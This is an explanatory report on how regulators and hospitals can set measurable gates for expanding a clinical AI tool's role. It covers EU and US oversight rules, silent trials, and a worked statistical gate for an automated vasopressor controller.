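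Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a stop in a safe state. The oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy.

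Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each action, so it leaves room for autonomous control. For a ventilator, stopping in a safe state would mean switching to its fallback mode. No one could press a stop button in the seconds before a defibrillator's shock, so people would have to oversee a defibrillator controlled by machine learning mainly by setting limits beforehand and reading its records afterwards. The duty concerning automation bias is weak, because a tired doctor who is aware of the bias can still miss a wrong dose.

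The Act has its own version of a change control plan. Changes that a maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. A change to the intended purpose does count and requires a new assessment, so a move from advice to control would need one in Europe too.

### What each system decides by

| Factor | US decision-support exemption | FDA's suggested grid | EU device classes | EU AI Act |
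|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Depends on who gets the advice and what data the software analyses | Realistic outputs count as well as the stated purpose | The stated purpose determines which rule applies | High-risk status mostly follows from the device class |
| Autonomy | The professional must keep the decision | One of the two axes | Closed-loop treatment goes in class III | Oversight must match it |
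| Severity of harm | Not one of the four criteria | The other axis | The main factor for advice | Oversight must match the risk |
| Time available | Urgent decisions lose the exemption | Can affect the consequences, but has no axis | Explicit only for monitoring, as "immediate danger" | No specific test |

These systems handle time less consistently than any other factor, although it often determines whether a person can prevent an injury. The US exemption considers time, but only to decide whether software is a device. Once a product is regulated as a device, none of the four sets a minimum time for a clinician to respond or a minimum share of errors that the clinician must catch. A manufacturer can describe its product as supervised in either jurisdiction, and the reviewer has to work out from the evidence whether the supervisor could act soon enough.

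## Writing and checking the criteria for each stage

Neither US nor European law sets a maximum failure rate that software must meet before its role can be widened, so manufacturers and hospitals have to write that criterion themselves. A good criterion is clear enough that an outsider could tell from the records whether the system met it. Most published schemes for introducing medical AI in stages list the stages in order but don't specify what results a system needs to move to the next one.

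### Stages with and without numbers

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, propose three levels of authority for clinical AI. At the first, the system detects and flags problems. At the second, it makes recommendations and a person reviews every output. At the third, it takes limited direct action in defined cases, under continued supervision. The scheme does not include autonomous control.

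A system moves up a stage after "confirmed reliability", and again after "convincing evidence" of safe behaviour. Zabolotnii and colleagues list 16 measures that could make those phrases concrete, such as how often clinicians change the AI's output, but leave the thresholds to later work. Some thresholds would be hard to choose. If clinicians change only 2% of outputs, the advice may be excellent, or the clinicians may have stopped checking it. A hospital could tell which only by planting errors, as the Imperial researchers did with their sepsis recommendations.

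*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for the first small studies in which AI advice affects real patients. The checklist covers what researchers should report, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it doesn't show that a study was well done. For example, a team that never measured how users improved with practice can satisfy the item on this by saying so and giving a reason. The experts who chose the items left out users' trust in the AI because there is no accepted way to measure it.

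DECIDE-AI allows developers to modify the system during a study if they report the changes. That makes sense while the design is still being worked out, but results from a version that no longer exists shouldn't count towards passing a gate.

The pathway for joint replacement surgery has the clearest rules for reducing an AI tool's role. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (Yapıcı, 2026) describes five steps, the last of which includes triggers, agreed in advance, for retraining, restricting or withdrawing a tool. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (Longo, Merone and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-stage framework and the research ethics board approval each stage requires.

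| Scheme | Stages | Numerical pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Zabolotnii and colleagues | Alerts, reviewed recommendations, limited direct action | None; names 16 measures |
| DECIDE-AI | Covers one stage, early live use of decision support | None; says what to report |
| Yapıcı | Define the task, validate, run silently, use under supervision, monitor | None; asks for triggers set in advance |
| Longo and colleagues | Old records, silent running, use in care | None; asks for suspension thresholds |
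| The FDA's 2013 conditions for SEDASYS | Anaesthetist on site, then possibly not | Yes; for example, fewer than two rescues in 7,430 patients |

A general scheme can't reasonably give one number for both an implant planner and a drug pump. But somebody has to choose the number for each product, and these schemes give little guidance on how.

Most AI for intensive care hasn't reached the point where the choice would matter. In *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, Żerdziński, Janiec and colleagues (2025) rated 34 systematic reviews from 0 to 3 on the strength of the evidence and on how far the tools had entered practice. For evidence, 23 reviews reached level 1 (testing on patients from another place or period) and nine reached level 2 (a prospective study). For practice, 29 stayed at 0, and only five contained any sign of use beyond offline tests. None reached level 3, routine use,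 on either scale.

The count is a rough guide, because reviews lag behind products and many of these reviews drew on the same studies. Żerdziński and colleagues conclude that the evidence justifies further prospective studies and tightly governed pilots. For most of these tools, the next gate is therefore into or out of a silent trial, and they are a long way from controlling treatment.

### What a silent trial can catch

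A silent trial in Toronto shows how much can go wrong between a good test score and clinical use. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022, *The silent trial*) trained a model to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys had a blockage that would need surgery. They scored it by how reliably it ranked blocked kidneys above unblocked ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.90 on images held back from the original data.

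The silent trial covered 523 kidneys from August to December 2020. In it, the score fell to 0.50, and the model labelled every kidney as blocked.

The new patients were younger, and the split between left and right blocked kidneys was different, so the researchers adjusted the model for age and side. This barely helped. The main cause was the image format. The original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before analysis, the score rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91.

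Reading the model's code or repeating the original test would not have revealed this fault, which did not lead to any child being treated. The trial also shows how to set a target. Clinicians decided in advance that the model should catch 90% of blocked kidneys, because a missed blockage does more harm than a false alarm. The final version caught 97% but correctly cleared only 54% of healthy kidneys.

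Kwong and colleagues also report that the model caught more than 90% of blocked kidneys in every subgroup they checked. But only six of the blocked kidneys in the second trial came from girls, and catching all six is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%. A gate that requires good performance in every group therefore needs a minimum number of cases in each.

Silent running tests how the data pipeline and alerts work in practice, as well as the model. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists missing data, delays and too many alerts to be practical among the problems to check for. The results can also directly inform the next decision. The NHS team in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used its silent results to choose the software's settings and prepare a formal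 safety case.

Hospitals vary a lot in how long they run these trials. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence to predict clinical deterioration in adult hospitals* found that trials of tools that predict when a patient will deteriorate lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. Duration is a poor basis for a safety claim, though, because a busy ward may collect as much data in three weeks as a small one does in a year.

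### A gate for a vasopressor advisor

Suppose a hospital uses software that reads a patient's blood pressure and recommends a rate for noradrenaline, a common vasopressor. A nurse decides whether to set that rate. The hospital now wants the software to change the rate itself while the nurse watches, which would move it from decision support to supervised action. The figures in this gate are illustrative, and a clinical team would have to choose its own.

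| Element | Entry for this gate | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted action | Change the rate every 5 minutes, by up to 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, below a maximum the doctor sets, with a nurse at the bedside | Staff letting the software do more than anyone tested |
| Patients | Adults with septic shock, a pressure sensor in an artery and no other vasopressor | Applying results to patients unlike those in the test |
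| Software version | Version 4.1, frozen, with one model of pump and one of monitor | Counting an old version's record for a new one |
| Hazardous event | Advice to raise the rate when average pressure is really above 90 mmHg, or to lower it when pressure is really below 55 | Arguing afterwards about what counts |
| Maximum rate | Below one event per 10,000 patient-hours, with 95% confidence | Calling any result "reliable" |
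| Exposure required | 47,400 patient-hours with no more than one event, counting at most 72 hours from each patient | Treating a quiet fortnight as proof |
| Who judges events | Two intensive care doctors from another hospital, and a third if they disagree | Supporters of the project explaining events away |
| Stopping rule | A second event fails this version; an event that injures a patient also pauses its use | Collecting data until the result looks good |
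| Fallback | Hold the last rate based on a reliable reading, sound an alarm and hand over to the nurse | Blood pressure collapsing because the pump stopped |
| Who signs | The head of intensive care and the head of patient safety, after the control tests described below; the manufacturer has no vote | Nobody being answerable for the decision |

The word "really" matters in the definition of a hazardous event because the sensor can be wrong. If it reads 50 when the true pressure is 95, advice to raise the rate looks correct on the screen. The judges therefore need other evidence, such as an arm-cuff reading, and the hospital has to collect it routinely.

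Only hours when the software is giving advice should count toward the gate. Yapıcı describes a program for recognising joint implants on X-rays that was 97% accurate on images from outside its own hospital. But it accepted only 9.9% of those images as familiar and marked 33% as definitely unfamiliar. A vasopressor advisor that stops giving advice whenever a patient becomes unstable could accumulate thousands of safe hours in the same way. The gate could require it to give advice at least 95% of the time.

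A limit of one event per 10,000 hours would still allow about 17 events a year across 20 beds in constant use, which add up to 175,200 hours. Existing systems may be far from meeting it. The retrained AI Clinician made a hazardous recommendation at about one decision point in 52. If each decision covered four hours, that is one every 208 patient-hours, or about 48 times the limit. The comparison is loose because the AI Clinician's hazards included fluid doses and were defined differently.

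### Where the number of hours comes from

If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing any particular number of them:

chance of *k* events = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* ÷ *k*!

Here *m* is the expected number of events, the true rate multiplied by the hours observed. For a system exactly at the limit, *m* is the hours observed divided by 10,000.

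The simplest gate allows no events. A system whose event rate is at the limit has a chance of e^(−*m*) of showing none, and it should pass no more than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*m*) to 0.05 gives *m* = 2.996, or about 30,000 hours. Twenty beds provide 480 patient-hours a day, so this takes about 62 days if every bed always holds a patient on the drug, and about six months if only a third of them do.

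If a gate allows one event, the chance of passing it is the chance of no events plus the chance of one, which is e^(−*m*) × (1 + *m*). That falls to 5% when *m* is 4.744, or about 47,400 hours.

| Events allowed | Patient-hours needed | Days on 20 full beds | Chance of passing at 1 event per 10,000 hours | Chance of passing at 1 event per 50,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 62 | 5% | 55% |
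| 1 | 47,400 | 99 | 5% | 75% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 131 | 5% | 87% |

The last column shows why the worked gate allows one event. A system with one event per 50,000 hours is five times safer than the limit requires. In 30,000 hours it would have 0.6 events on average, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.6), or 55%. A gate that allows no events would therefore reject this good system almost half the time. Allowing one event takes another 37 days but raises the system's chance of passing to 75%, without making a system at the limit more likely to pass.

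The hospital has to choose the row before it starts. If it could choose the zero-event gate and then extend to 47,400 hours after seeing one event, a system at the limit would have two ways to pass, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

Missed events have a similar effect. If the reviewers find only 80% of the real events, the count is 20% too low, and the zero-event gate needs about 37,400 hours instead of 30,000. The hospital can estimate the share they miss by having a second team search a sample of the records.

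### Events that come in clusters

The formula assumes that events are independent of each other. In patients this is often false, because whatever caused the software to make one error is usually still present an hour later.

Say each patient receives the drug for 72 hours, so 30,000 hours come from about 417 patients. One patient in 200 has a leaking heart valve that distorts the pressure signal. The software goes wrong three times in each of those patients and never in anyone else. The average rate is one event per 4,800 hours, about twice the limit.

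If those events were independent, as the formula assumes, the system would pass the zero-event gate only about 0.2% of the time. But it will pass whenever none of the 417 patients has the valve problem, and the chance of that is about 12%, roughly 60 times higher.

This is why the worked gate counts at most 72 hours from each patient, so that 47,400 hours must come from at least 659 patients. Otherwise, a few people who stay for weeks could supply much of the exposure. The hospital should also count how many patients had an event. If none of 417 did, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about one patient in 140 would. This is a much less impressive but more honest way to report the result than one event in 10,000 hours.

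No realistic sample will include enough people with every rare condition, so the team can either seek out patients with the conditions most likely to confuse the software or exclude them from the permitted group. Events can also cluster by ward or by batch of equipment, as happened with the Libre 3 sensors from one production line, so hours from several hospitals are better evidence than the same number from one.

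### Why these hours don't prove that control is safe

In all the hours so far, the software has only given advice while nurses set the rate. Once it sets the rate itself, it may encounter situations that the nurses never let develop.

In a simplified example, a patient's blood pressure is 60 and the target is 70. Raising the drug's infusion rate by 0.05 raises the pressure by 10, but only after ten minutes, because the drug must travel through the tubing and take effect. Every five minutes, the software recommends a rate change proportional to the gap between the reading and the target. In the silent trial, an experienced nurse raises the rate once and waits.

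| Minute | Pressure in the silent trial | Software's unseen advice | Pressure with the software in control | Change it makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | Raise by 0.05 | 60 | Up 0.05 |
| 5 | 60 | Raise by 0.05 | 60 | Up 0.05 |
| 10 | 70 | No change | 70 | None |
| 15 | 70 | No change | 80 | Down 0.05 |
| 20 | 70 | No change | 80 | Down 0.05 |
| 25 | 70 | No change | 70 | None |
| 30 | 70 | No change | 60 | Up 0.05 |

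Reviewers of the silent trial would see two sensible recommendations and then a steady patient. If the software were in control, it would add the second increase to the first, the pressure would overshoot, and the cycle would repeat every half-hour. In a patient who responds twice as strongly, the pressure would reach 100 after 15 minutes. However long the silent trial ran, it would not reveal this fault if all the nurses acted like this one.

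*AI as an intervention* recommends combining silent trials with off-policy evaluation. But for a controller that acts every five minutes, off-policy evaluation would run short of matching records even faster than it did for the AI Clinician. The hospital would still need a prospective study, the last of the FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation.

Before that, the hospital or manufacturer can run the software on simulated patients. A simulator would show the swings in the table within seconds. Testers could then try longer delays and stronger responses, including combinations too dangerous to try on people. But 30,000 simulated hours without an event show only that the software works in the simulator. If the simulator's designers left out the leaking heart valve, those hours don't test how the software handles one.

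Next, in the first sessions with real patients, a separate program could limit doses by letting the software move the rate only between the nurse's setting and 0.05 above it. In the example, this limit would block the second increase, and the pressure would settle at 70. In the patient who responds twice as strongly, the pressure would swing between 60 and 80 instead of reaching 100, so staff would see the fault while it was still fairly harmless. But the limit hides what the software would do with more freedom, so hours at limited doses can't count as evidence for full doses.

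Longo and colleagues put any use that affects treatment in their final stage, which requires review by the full ethics board, a way for clinicians to override the software, and written grounds for shutting it down. In a supervised session, a clinician with no other task stands by the pump. The judges should count an event every time that clinician steps in to prevent a hazard, because otherwise an alert supervisor would make poor software look safe.

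Three hundred of these four-hour sessions provide only 1,200 hours. If none has an event, the hospital can be 95% confident only that the event rate is below one per 400 hours. This rules out frequent faults like the swinging pressure but falls far short of showing a rate below one per 10,000 hours. It may be enough for supervised action, if drills show that nurses notice a bad change in time to reverse it. It would not be enough for autonomous control, for which the 47,400-hour count has to start again from zero with the software setting the full dose.

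### What the hospital has to provide

Each gate applies to software in a particular place, with particular staff and equipment. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, issued guidance on using AI responsibly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists the guidance's seven elements: governance, privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

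The Joint Commission and CHAI describe the guidance as an initial, high-level document. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that the Joint Commission has since launched a certification for hospitals that can show they have the governance, safeguards and monitoring in place. This certification may show that a hospital can run a gate properly, but it can't show that any particular controller has passed one.

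Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, derive a similar list from medical law, but put an accountable owner and a minimum of local validation at the top. Both would matter for the vasopressor controller. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) advises hospitals to ask vendors for their data on bias and then test on local data. The Toronto kidney model shows why a vendor's own results aren't enough, since a change of file format alone made it useless.

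The owner should be a named person who has the authority to switch the controller off and a deputy for nights and holidays. Longo and colleagues warn that project teams often break up when a study ends, leaving a model that nobody maintains.

Logs need to record each reading, the software version, the rate it ordered, the rate the pump delivered and anything the nurse did. Santangelo and colleagues point out that without such records it may be impossible to establish what caused an injury. They want contracts to specify who can access the logs. A hospital should settle this before it buys the system, because a manufacturer facing a lawsuit has little reason to share them.

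Santangelo and colleagues also argue that the power to override a system means little if staffing or time pressure makes a proper review unrealistic. A hospital can test this with unannounced drills on a simulated patient. In each drill, the software wrongly raises the rate, and the nurse has two minutes to notice, stop it and set a safe rate by hand. If nurses succeed in all 59 of 59 drills, the hospital can be 95% confident that they would fail less than 5% of the time. The drills should include night shifts and, if the unit normally works that way, nurses who are looking after a second patient. If nurses fail the drills, the hospital has to provide more staff or limit the software to giving advice. The FDA similarly made the use of SEDASYS depend on which staff were in the building.

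Voluntary incident reports help hospitals learn from one another, but they are too incomplete for a gate that allows only one event. A program should search the logs for every dangerous pressure and every override, and send them all to the judges. Staff reports can then add what the logs don't record, such as a tube connected to the wrong line.

Withdrawal triggers need numbers too. The hospital might return the software to giving advice if it has two or more events in any block of 10,000 patient-hours, which is three weeks with 20 beds full. If a fault raised the rate to one event per 2,000 hours, this trigger would detect it within one block 96% of the time. A good system, with one event per 50,000 hours, would set off the trigger in fewer than 2% of blocks. Over a year, this gives about a one in four chance of an unnecessary suspension. Most hospitals could accept that, provided their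 nurses still know how to set the device's rate by hand.

Updates are the hardest condition to keep. Restarting the count of hours for every new version would delay security patches for months, but never restarting it would soon leave the hospital relying on evidence from software it no longer uses. One workable rule is to replay every logged input through the new version. If it orders exactly the same rate every time, those patients would have had the same treatment, so the hours can carry over. If even one rate differs, the new version goes back to the silent trial while the old one stays in use. The same rule should apply when the hospital changes its monitors or pumps. Longo and colleagues add that staff need a tested way to return to the previous version and a notice when the software's performance shifts.
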